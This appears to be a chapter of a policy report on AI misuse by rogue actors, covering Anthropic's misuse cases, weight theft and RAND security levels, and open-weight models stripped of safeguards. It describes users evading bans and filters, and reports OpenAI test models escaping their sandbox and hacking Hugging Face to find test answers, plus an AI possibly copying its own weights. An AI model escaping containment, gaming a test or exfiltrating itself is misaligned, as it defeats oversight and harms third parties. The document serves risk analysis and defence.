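Tests like these can't show who is actually trying. The best public evidence on that is Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, which describes five cases in biology. The company says it knows of no other private company that has published anything similar. In each case the users were working scientists, or people serving them, in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

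The longest of the five investigations began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, which can cause weeks of severe pain and fever, and concerned how well the virus spreads and how it evades the immune system. This kind of work, called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new or stronger properties, can help scientists design vaccines and treatments, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, yet they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

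Although the filter had blocked every exchange about the proposal, Anthropic kept investigating. It found that the request came through an online platform with dozens of life scientists as customers, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. In May Anthropic banned the accounts it could connect to the platform, helped take down the network behind it, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was using new accounts to keep developing the platform, and its customers were still using Claude. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, using software that Claude had largely written. The chikungunya research continued too, and Claude helped edit write-ups of it.

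In a second case, also from May 2026, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and why it causes severe disease outside the lungs. Bird flu has killed roughly half the people with confirmed infections, but it doesn't yet spread efficiently between people, so a version that did would be extremely dangerous. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the project was at an early stage and that the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus.

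Anthropic's filters kept this researcher off its better models, so all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, old or small models with lighter safeguards. Anthropic estimates that these gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and with planning and designing the study. This is probably the clearest success among the five cases, though it depends on those models being weak. If a company's cheapest models become as good as its best ones are now, lighter safeguards on them will be harder to justify.

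The filters did not intervene in the third case. An account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a full grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The application came from a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing one of its defences against the immune system. Understanding that defence would be just as useful to someone who wanted to strengthen the virus.

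The other two cases concerned toxins. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom components from several groups of animals, then a system for designing improved versions. The stated goal was new painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue also included starting points for molecules that paralyse. Another researcher redesigned several toxins by computer for a national research programme and asked Claude to describe them vaguely in the quarterly progress reports. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 because the users were in countries it doesn't serve.

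Claude helped with the toxin work largely without interruption, and Anthropic says this was by design. The filter is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Toxins don't spread from person to person, and these researchers were trained scientists working on new molecules. That leaves a gap where a rogue state might most want help. An actor trying to invent a weapon that existing controls don't cover would probably have trained staff and describe its work as medicine.

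None of the five cases shows that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic presents them as evidence that scientists connected to "state actors of concern" routinely get around its restrictions to do research with possible military uses, not as evidence of an imminent threat. It also looked at 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

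### The missile cell in northern Yemen

The most direct attempt at weapons work in Anthropic's report came from a group in northern Yemen that was running three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Anthropic doesn't say whom the group worked for. The Houthis, an armed movement that the United States redesignated as a terrorist organisation in 2025, have controlled much of northern Yemen since 2014, so a connection is plausible but unproven.

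These are conventional weapons, though a long-range missile could also carry a nuclear, chemical or biological warhead. The group used Claude in place of software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilise a missile in flight. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests.

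The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members asked Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that they ever had a working weapon in service. Anthropic closed their accounts, but they had already built simulation software that they could use without Claude.

Anthropic reports that the people in this case and three similar cases in China and Russia already had expertise and access to the equipment. Claude saved them programming work, but the Yemeni group's rocket still seems to have failed. Its members were probably more like an understaffed engineering team than the novices the biology filters are meant to stop.

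The case also illustrates how companies protect some subjects better than others. Anthropic says it only recently introduced filters to better detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives. Its biology filters, which it introduced earlier, stopped the chikungunya proposal at once.

Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected, so its report would leave out anyone who hid their purpose completely or went straight to a company that watches less carefully. The report therefore can't be used to estimate what share of dangerous projects Anthropic catches. Its cases may also make the safeguards look more effective than they are, because the chikungunya investigation began with a blocked request. As with Anthropic's distillation claims, outsiders can't check the evidence. Still, Anthropic admits facts that reflect poorly on it, including that the platform's operator returned within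 days and that the toxin research went ahead.

### Telling dangerous research from ordinary science

Biologists call research dual-use when it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A vaccine developer may need to know how a virus escapes the immune system, and a weapons maker may want the same knowledge. Several national weapons programmes have included botulinum toxin, which is also used in Botox to treat wrinkles and migraines. A filter that checks only the text of a question may not be able to distinguish peaceful from harmful uses, because the wording may be identical.

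Asking users what their work is for doesn't reliably identify attackers. Only a careless attacker would admit to wanting to kill people, and Anthropic treats open malice as a sign that somebody is unsophisticated. A scientist may also give an honest answer that is wrong. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Its deputy director, Ken Alibek, who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the programme's real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle. A virologist in such a programme today could sincerely tell an AI company that the research was harmless.

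Because attackers are rare, a strict filter can block far more harmless users than dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people ask a model advanced biology questions and ten of them want to hurt people. A filter that stops 99 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others would stop nearly all ten, but it would also block about 10,000 harmless users. That is about a thousand students, doctors and researchers for every attacker stopped. This might be justified if it kept somebody from starting a pandemic, but not if the attacker could get the same answer from a textbook or another company.

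Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of more than 1,000 test questions written by experts, tries to measure both harmful answers and needless refusals. It pairs each malicious question with a harmless one on a similar subject and scores a model separately on each kind of failure. A model that refused everything would have a perfect score for harmful answers and a terrible one for needless refusals. The scores don't reflect how much harm a refusal does, though. A refusal might delay a student by ten minutes but a team responding to an outbreak by days.

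Anthropic accepted more of this drawback with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards restrict a wide range of questions on dual-use biology. The company says it could show that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they would help a sophisticated user do dangerous research, but it can no longer show this for its current ones. For cases like the venom catalogue, it argues that only vetted users should get help with frontier biology, with records that let the company spot misuse afterwards, rather than that filters should be stricter. To vet users, the company would still have to judge researchers whose governments may be deceiving them.

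Blocking too many requests can also weaken security. In the chikungunya case, the platform's operator wanted to keep academic customers who were annoyed by blocked requests, so it adapted the service to suit them. Their questions then went to another company's model, where Anthropic could neither see nor refuse them.

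## Could rogue actors steal a model's weights?

An intelligence service with experienced hackers could probably steal a frontier model's weights if it made the theft a priority. Few terrorist groups, if any, could do it without help from a state, an insider or a hired hacker. As of December 2025, there were no publicly confirmed thefts of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. But weights have leaked, employees have stolen related secrets, and in April 2026 outsiders gained access to a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners.

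### Why theft would be worse than a jailbreak

A company can notice a jailbreak, fix the weakness or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once somebody has stolen the weights. The thief can run the model unseen, train away its refusals and give copies to other people. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could spread a version without safeguards very widely.

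Theft would also bypass customer vetting. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, a thief who copied the weights would get the abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved organisations.

The thief would also avoid nearly all the cost of making the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that someone with the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its structure, which they might work out from the weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while RAND put the cost of running one at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

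### How RAND ranks attackers and defences

The RAND report, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the usual reference for how well developers protect their weights. The team interviewed 32 experts from government, security companies and AI developers, and listed 38 kinds of attack in nine classes:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen login details
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system
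- attacks specific to AI
- eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks
- physical entry
- tampering with suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or threatening staff

RAND's 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights" identified 38 ways to attack the systems that hold a model's weights, and attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Protection against one type of attack does little against the others, so a company with excellent software security could still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

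RAND described five levels of attacker and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at a given security level should usually withstand attackers at the matching level and below.

| Security level | Largest attack it should usually withstand | Who might carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, or strong groups making little effort |
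| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources behind them | Many intelligence agencies and state-backed hacking groups |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

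The largest practical change comes between SL2 and SL3, because SL3 requires a developer to assume that the thief may already work there, while SL2 does not cover insiders. For SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights and that at least two people should approve any change to sensitive code. At SL4 the developer keeps the weights on physically separate machines behind four independent layers of security, and SL5 calls for eight layers.

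The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more about higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND's ratings are rough averages of these opinions, and nobody has measured how often such attacks succeed against AI companies. Each rating describes a single operation, but the leading states can mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, so a defence that usually works may still fail eventually.

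### What level developers have reached

No public body rates AI developers on RAND's scale. The closest thing is an informal guess by Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit working on the scale's highest level. In a May 2025 talk, she estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were still much lower (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). Her estimate is old and she gave no data for it, but she works with security staff from these companies.

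Later evidence is consistent with her guess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 new security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states, which roughly matches SL3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said that some developers had committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. It also said that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

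A security commitment doesn't prove that a company has done the work, and outsiders can't check. On the public evidence, the best-protected companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined intelligence service. A thief can also target the least protected developer whose model is good enough.

### Slowing the copy

Weights are unusually large for secrets. RAND expected the biggest models to fill a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more. A data-centre connection of ten gigabits a second could move a terabyte in about 13 minutes. If the company lets only one gigabyte an hour leave the machines that hold the weights, copying a terabyte takes 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, giving its staff much longer to notice the theft.

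The limit need not interfere much with ordinary use, because a model's answers take up far less data than its weights. One gigabyte holds more than 150 million English words. A very popular service might produce more than that in an hour, but it would run in several data centres, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit.

Forty-two days is too optimistic, however, because a thief might not need the whole file. RAND gives two reasons:

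- The thief could store each number less precisely. A model that uses 16 bits for each weight still works fairly well with four, which cuts the file to 250 gigabytes and the copying time to about ten days.
- Part of a model might be enough. If a quarter of the compressed file gave the thief dangerous abilities, copying it would take less than three days.

RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is a tenth of the full size or less. For a one-terabyte model, that is at most 100 gigabytes, which an attacker could steal in about four days at a gigabyte an hour.

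RAND's suggested limits are much stricter. At SL4, the data leaving the protected machines in a year should total no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. A thief who used the full allowance would need 20 years to copy a one-terabyte file and two years to copy a tenth of it. At SL3, RAND suggests that up to 50 approved researchers might each have an account that lets them take out one gigabyte a month. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to copy the full terabyte, but all 50 working together could do it in 20 months.

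At SL4, the limit on outgoing data must be built into the hardware, such as a cable that cannot carry more, because a hacker who controls a computer can change its software settings. A hardware limit still doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk. RAND's experts argued heatedly over the idea. Some thought it would prevent theft with little disruption to legitimate work, while others considered it ineffective and disruptive. Any given limit also protects less as researchers learn to fit the same ability into smaller models, which take less time to transfer.

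### Why SL5 would take years

In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5. In March 2026 the task force published a first draft of how a company might do so, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, when a company that had prepared should be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It concentrates on the preparations that take longest and that nobody could add in a hurry.

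The draft bases its rules for data centres on those that the US government uses for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence, including shielding against signals that leak from equipment. The AI chips also need new security features, such as ones that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Chip makers take years to develop such features, and makers of current commercial chips do not claim to protect data against physical tampering. The company must also check its suppliers, since an attacker who altered a chip in the factory could get around all the other protections.

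Under the draft, the weights would be kept in "weight enclaves." Each enclave would occupy a single building, run only approved software and have a hardware limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. Companies that train one model across several sites might find this unworkable, and the draft lists the problem as unsolved.

Vetting people may be the hardest part of protecting a model's weights. The drafters want the company to vet anyone who enters a protected area alone, interview their references and restrict what they do after leaving. They aren't sure a private company can vet people well enough without government powers. In her talk, Thiergart argued that government security clearances are too slow for the industry and that AI companies depend heavily on foreign engineers whom they could not replace.

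An SL5 network would also have no connection to the outside world, so a company could not use it to serve the public. The drafters mainly have in mind a developer that uses AI to automate its own research. RAND likewise wrote that companies need more research before they can offer a model to customers at SL5. So even if the task force meets its dates, the models that companies sell will probably have weaker protection than the ones they keep for themselves. The standard is also voluntary, and a company could prepare for SL5 without ever switching to it.

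### Leaks, thefts and break-ins so far

The best-known loss of weights was a leak by someone who had permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted the weights online, and Meta could not get them back. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an early customer's employee had leaked an older model. RAND counts LLaMA, and arguably Mistral's model, as among the most capable of their time. Neither leak seems to have involved breaking into the developer's systems, which may be why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights.

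The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. According to RAND, most advanced hacking operations run for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed knew of state attacks that had never become public. A thief who wanted to use a model quietly would also have reason to keep the theft secret.

Prosecutors have had more success against employees who stole other secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Ding took more than 500 documents, according to Thiergart. In 2012, in an older case that RAND cites, a US court sentenced a Motorola employee to four years in prison for stealing trade secrets before she boarded a plane to China. Both cases show that employees can take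 valuable technical files from well-defended companies, though neither involved a model's weights.

In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and used it regularly afterwards, though not for hacking, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group also guessed where to find the model, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Two weeks later the group still had access.

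Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. According to The Next Web, it had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. Nothing suggests that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. Although Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, within a day it lost control of who was using the model, because a contractor's employee was involved. A terrorist sympathiser in the same job might have had the same opportunity.

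### Stealing the methods instead

A thief could also take the knowledge of how to train a good model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify 44 ways of stealing such methods, six of which are specific to methods rather than weights. They consider methods harder to protect because they are scattered through computer code, internal documents, conversations and employees' memories. Some important ideas would fit into a few sentences, and a limit on data transfers can't stop somebody from repeating them in conversation.

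Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists to help judge the risks. The specialists were most concerned about people, including staff who say too much at conferences or in casual conversation. They also rated several routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs. The sample was small, and the ratings were opinions rather than data on actual incidents.

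Stolen methods are much less useful than stolen weights to an actor without chips. Weights work as soon as the thief can run them, while a training method requires computers, data and engineers. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for training halves every eight months. At that rate, stealing methods worth two years of progress would cut the computing a country needed to an eighth. Even then, the 1,300 chips that Iran's earmarked budget might buy would provide only about a fourteenth of the computing needed to complete a Grok 4-sized run in 100 days.

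The exception is a method for improving an existing model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these methods are often cheap and could let a small team strengthen a model that anyone can download. A state with a few hundred chips and some capable programmers would gain more from a secret method of this kind than from one for training a frontier model.

### Would AI make theft easier?

An accident in July 2026 suggests that AI could help rogue actors steal a model's weights. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and two unreleased models, one of them more capable than Sol, after reducing their tendency to refuse. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented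 cyber incident’*. The breach exposed internal data and users' login details. Unnamed people familiar with the attack told reporters that it took hours, whereas a talented human hacker would typically need a couple of weeks (Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*).

RAND defines its levels of attacker by the people, time and money an operation takes. If an AI can do weeks of expert work in hours, three people might manage what used to take ten, and a group could move up a level without recruiting anybody. That is an inference from one case, in which the target was not a developer guarding a frontier model and the attackers were AI models that were unreleased or had weakened refusals. A rogue actor would find such models hard to get. A group using a company's public service would first have to get past its safeguards against hacking, and the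 company might notice what the group was trying to do.

Defenders can use the same skills, and developers usually have the best models first. Over time, the kind of early access Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview partners might leave a well-run company with fewer flaws to exploit. A company that is slow to install patches would be worse off, because AI also helps attackers find unpatched flaws.

AI helps thieves least with attacks that don't depend on software. A hacking model can't make a cable carry more data than its hardware allows, and it can't take a disk past a guard. As hacking models improve, hardware limits and physical security therefore become more important, and insiders become more useful to thieves.

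The model itself might act as an insider. Thiergart and colleagues consider the possibility that an AI tries to copy its own weights out of the company, though their draft contains no measures designed specifically to stop this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about a more ordinary risk: an AI assistant with access to a company's files could show restricted information to the wrong employee, so a spy might need only a junior job to get it.

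### Who could do it

North Korea is probably the rogue state best able to steal a model. RAND cites a claim that it spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on hacking, though the claim comes from a defector who spoke to the BBC in 2015 and may be far off. The operations that SL4 protection is meant to stop cost up to $10 million each. North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange, so they can afford one. North Korea also has remote workers who apply for jobs at AI companies under false names. Thiergart and her fellow drafters propose interviewing applicants' references, partly to catch such impostors, but few companies do this.

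Iran also has experienced state hackers, who are probably as capable as North Korea's or slightly less so. Neither country's hackers are publicly known to have stolen a model's weights, and AI companies have improved their security. Either country could also get a copy from a more capable state that had stolen one, but that state would risk exposing its own theft and losing control of who used the model next.

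RAND lists well-resourced terrorist organisations among the attackers that SL3 should stop, but that category assumes ten experienced professionals and existing hacking infrastructure. That description fits a major criminal gang better than most terrorist groups. The Islamic State's best-known data theft depended on a sympathiser, the Kosovan hacker Ardit Ferizi, who broke into an American company in 2015 and gave the group personal details of about 1,300 US military and government staff. Stealing a customer list is much easier than taking a terabyte of model weights from a frontier developer unnoticed.

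A terrorist group would do better to find someone who already has access. An employee might copy the weights out of sympathy or for money, but at a company that meets SL3, only a few people could do so, and they would need a colleague's approval. A state sponsor could not take the weights back after sharing them with the group, and investigators might trace an attack to that state. If the weights leaked publicly, the group would need neither an accomplice nor a sponsor. Anyone, including a terrorist, could download LLaMA after it appeared online, and the same would be true of a stolen frontier model if the thief, or someone the thief had trusted, published it.

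## Do open-weight models give rogue actors the same abilities?

The best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, by a wide margin in hacking and a narrower one in scientific knowledge. But a rogue actor who downloads a model can use it unobserved and remove its refusals, which gives them access to everything the model can do. If they used a closed model instead, its filters might block the abilities they want.

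### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases and reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. If OpenAI found a serious fault in that model, it could publish a better one and hope that people switched.

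Once a model's weights are published, the developer also can't supervise its use, since there are no accounts to check or close and users can leave out any filters released with the weights. Licences don't reliably prevent misuse either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta's licence for its open models prohibited military use, yet people in China allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

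Open-weight models also leave outsiders with less evidence of misuse. Anthropic's investigation of the chikungunya proposal began with one blocked request, but the developer of a downloaded model never sees users' requests. The lack of known weapons work with open models is therefore very weak evidence that there isn't any.

The most detailed public plan for managing these risks comes from China. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, a developer formerly called Zhipu that publishes its own models' weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like an AI company's. A closed provider can try to turn some of these people away, but a model with published weights is available to all of them. Once a professional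 team has removed the safeguards from such a model and republished it, an ordinary user only has to download the result.

### Do the safeguards survive?

Safeguards on open-weight models seldom survive if somebody wants to remove them. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 modifying a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, and afterwards it refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. By July 2026 researchers had selectively removed refusals from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Casper and colleagues write that people have modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They also report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse, so criminals already use modified open models.

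Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless extra training reduced a model's refusals.

Removing the refusals has made some models perform measurably worse, however. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well the very largest recent models withstand the process or what abilities they lose. A trained chemist might notice the loss and work around it, but a novice probably wouldn't, and would be more likely to act on a wrong answer.

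### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, published a pilot test of how AI models respond to terrorists' requests. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. The testers asked each question once, with no jailbreak or follow-up. To check whether a terrorist could find the same material with a search engine, they also ran automated web searches on each subject and graded the difference. About a third of the answers gave real help towards making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what the searches found.

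The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of answers, the model warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. Third parties had deliberately stripped two of the 27 models of safeguards and published them. One of these complied with 89 per cent of the requests and the other with all of them.

The pilot is good evidence, though from only two examples, that a stripped model will answer almost anything, but it is much weaker evidence about weapons of mass destruction. The organisation has listed 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them, including everyday concerns such as planning and avoiding detection. Fifteen models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate and usable instructions. But that category includes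 both nerve agents and home-made bombs, and the example the organisation describes concerns conventional explosives. The graders also judged text, and good written answers did not enable most of Hong and colleagues' volunteers to complete the laboratory work.

Some of the figures are probably too low, since a real user would ask again after a refusal. The pilot also included too few closed models, only four, to show whether open models are less safe than closed ones when used as published. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, but Falcon3's result holds only if users don't modify the model.

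### What open models know about biology and chemistry

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers trained the model for misuse to find out how much it could help a hostile user. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory know-how. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models, and released it.

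Newer open models are considerably stronger. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran it on rented servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent. CAISI turned off the American models' filters for these tests.

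| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another computer language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On the graduate-level questions, GLM-5.2 is about four points behind the best closed model. On the olympiad problems, it is about five points behind Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and 8.5 points behind Claude Mythos Preview. The standard errors on these scores run up to about three points, so chance may explain some of the smaller gaps. On programming and hacking tasks, which take many steps, GLM-5.2 achieves about a third to two-thirds of what the closed models do. None of these tests is about weapons, and the graduate-level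 questions may be too easy to separate the best models. Still, open models seem to gain textbook and research knowledge sooner than the ability to carry out long tasks.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent that July. An open model now has the general ability of a closed one released five months after ChatGPT Agent, and anyone who downloads it can run it without the filters. Its biological ability might lag behind its general ability, but nobody has published a test that would show this.

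CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions with its original safeguards in place. The model answered them more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

As far as the public record shows, governments have tested Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 only for hacking. Moonshot began offering the model through its own service on 16 July 2026, and a week later CAISI (2026) and Britain's AISI published a joint evaluation. In a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It was better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

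The only evidence on biology is a weaker, private finding. In July, Mindgard, an AI security testing company, bypassed the safeguards of Kimi K2.6 and a version of K3 and got them to discuss biological weapons. Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Moonshot said it was reviewing the findings. There are even fewer public tests of open models on chemical weapons.

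Semafor's column *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* concluded that China's open models didn't yet appear capable enough to do much damage. The government tests mostly support this view for hacking, at least for summer 2026. It is harder to assess for known biological weapons, because Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that a lack of laboratory skill, rather than the model, holds novices back. The view is probably right for new weapons, because even Anthropic's strongest model had poor judgement in the company's exercises about which ideas were new and workable, and an open model that trails it is unlikely to do better. A narrow model trained on laboratory data might do better, since its usefulness doesn't depend on the general ability that these tests measure.

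### What it takes to run one

The largest open models need a lot of hardware just to hold them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Suppose that the user stores each one in 4 bits, which makes the file smaller at some cost in quality:

- 2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits.
- A byte is 8 bits, so that is 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes.
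- An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and 1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, so the user needs at least 18 chips just to hold the model.

The real number would be higher, because the chips also need memory for the conversation and H100s usually come eight to a server. The user would probably use three servers, or 24 chips. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits a weight, the precision that Z.ai seems to use. At that precision, Kimi K3 would need at least 35 chips. K3 uses only some of its weights for each word it writes, which saves computing, but it still has to keep all of them in memory.

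At the $2 per chip-hour that Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies, the minimum for Kimi K3 costs $36 an hour, or about $26,000 for 30 days. Prices vary, and a small customer might well pay twice as much. The same sum for smaller models gives:

| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits each | Fewest 80 GB chips | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 | about $1,400 |
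| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | about $10,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | about $26,000 |

These amounts are trivial for a state. Iran would need about 145,000 chips to train something like Grok 4 in 100 days, but only 24 to run Kimi K3. Iranian buyers might pay $90,000 a chip on the grey market, so 24 chips would cost about $2.2 million, or less than 2 per cent of the AI budget that Iranian officials had earmarked. If the single unnamed source's account of GPUs smuggled into North Korea is true, that country could easily have enough hardware too. Chip controls might keep both countries from training a frontier model, but they do almost nothing to stop either from running one that somebody else trained.

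A terrorist group with some money could pay too, though it would need an engineer who can make one model run across several servers. A lone individual would find this difficult and would more likely settle for a model that fits on a single machine. Tse and colleagues agree, and think misuse of the very largest open models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and modifying them takes a lot of computing and expertise.

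Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change much, because terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. Tech Against Terrorism replies that an open model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is such a tool. That seems true of a model that runs on one chip, but not yet of Kimi K3. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls at least ninefold a year, so the difference is shrinking.

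Not every user needs to own or rent chips, because firms already run open models for customers and charge for each request. Tech Against Terrorism warns that someone in a country with lax rules could use this approach to offer a frontier model stripped of its safeguards to anybody with an account. The platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case was already a step in that direction, since it passed scientists' questions to more permissive models and its customers didn't have to run anything themselves.

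### Filtering the training data

The most durable remedy is for developers to remove documents on hazardous subjects from the training text, so that the model never learns dangerous knowledge that a later user could restore. Tse and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on filtered text resisted attempts to restore the missing abilities far better than models that had learned the material and then received safety training. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. In one of those studies, by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

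Filtering training data doesn't always work. OpenAI's researchers found that it had little effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues can't say exactly why, partly because developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how. They think filtering works when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but not when they target a narrow topic or a general habit such as refusing.

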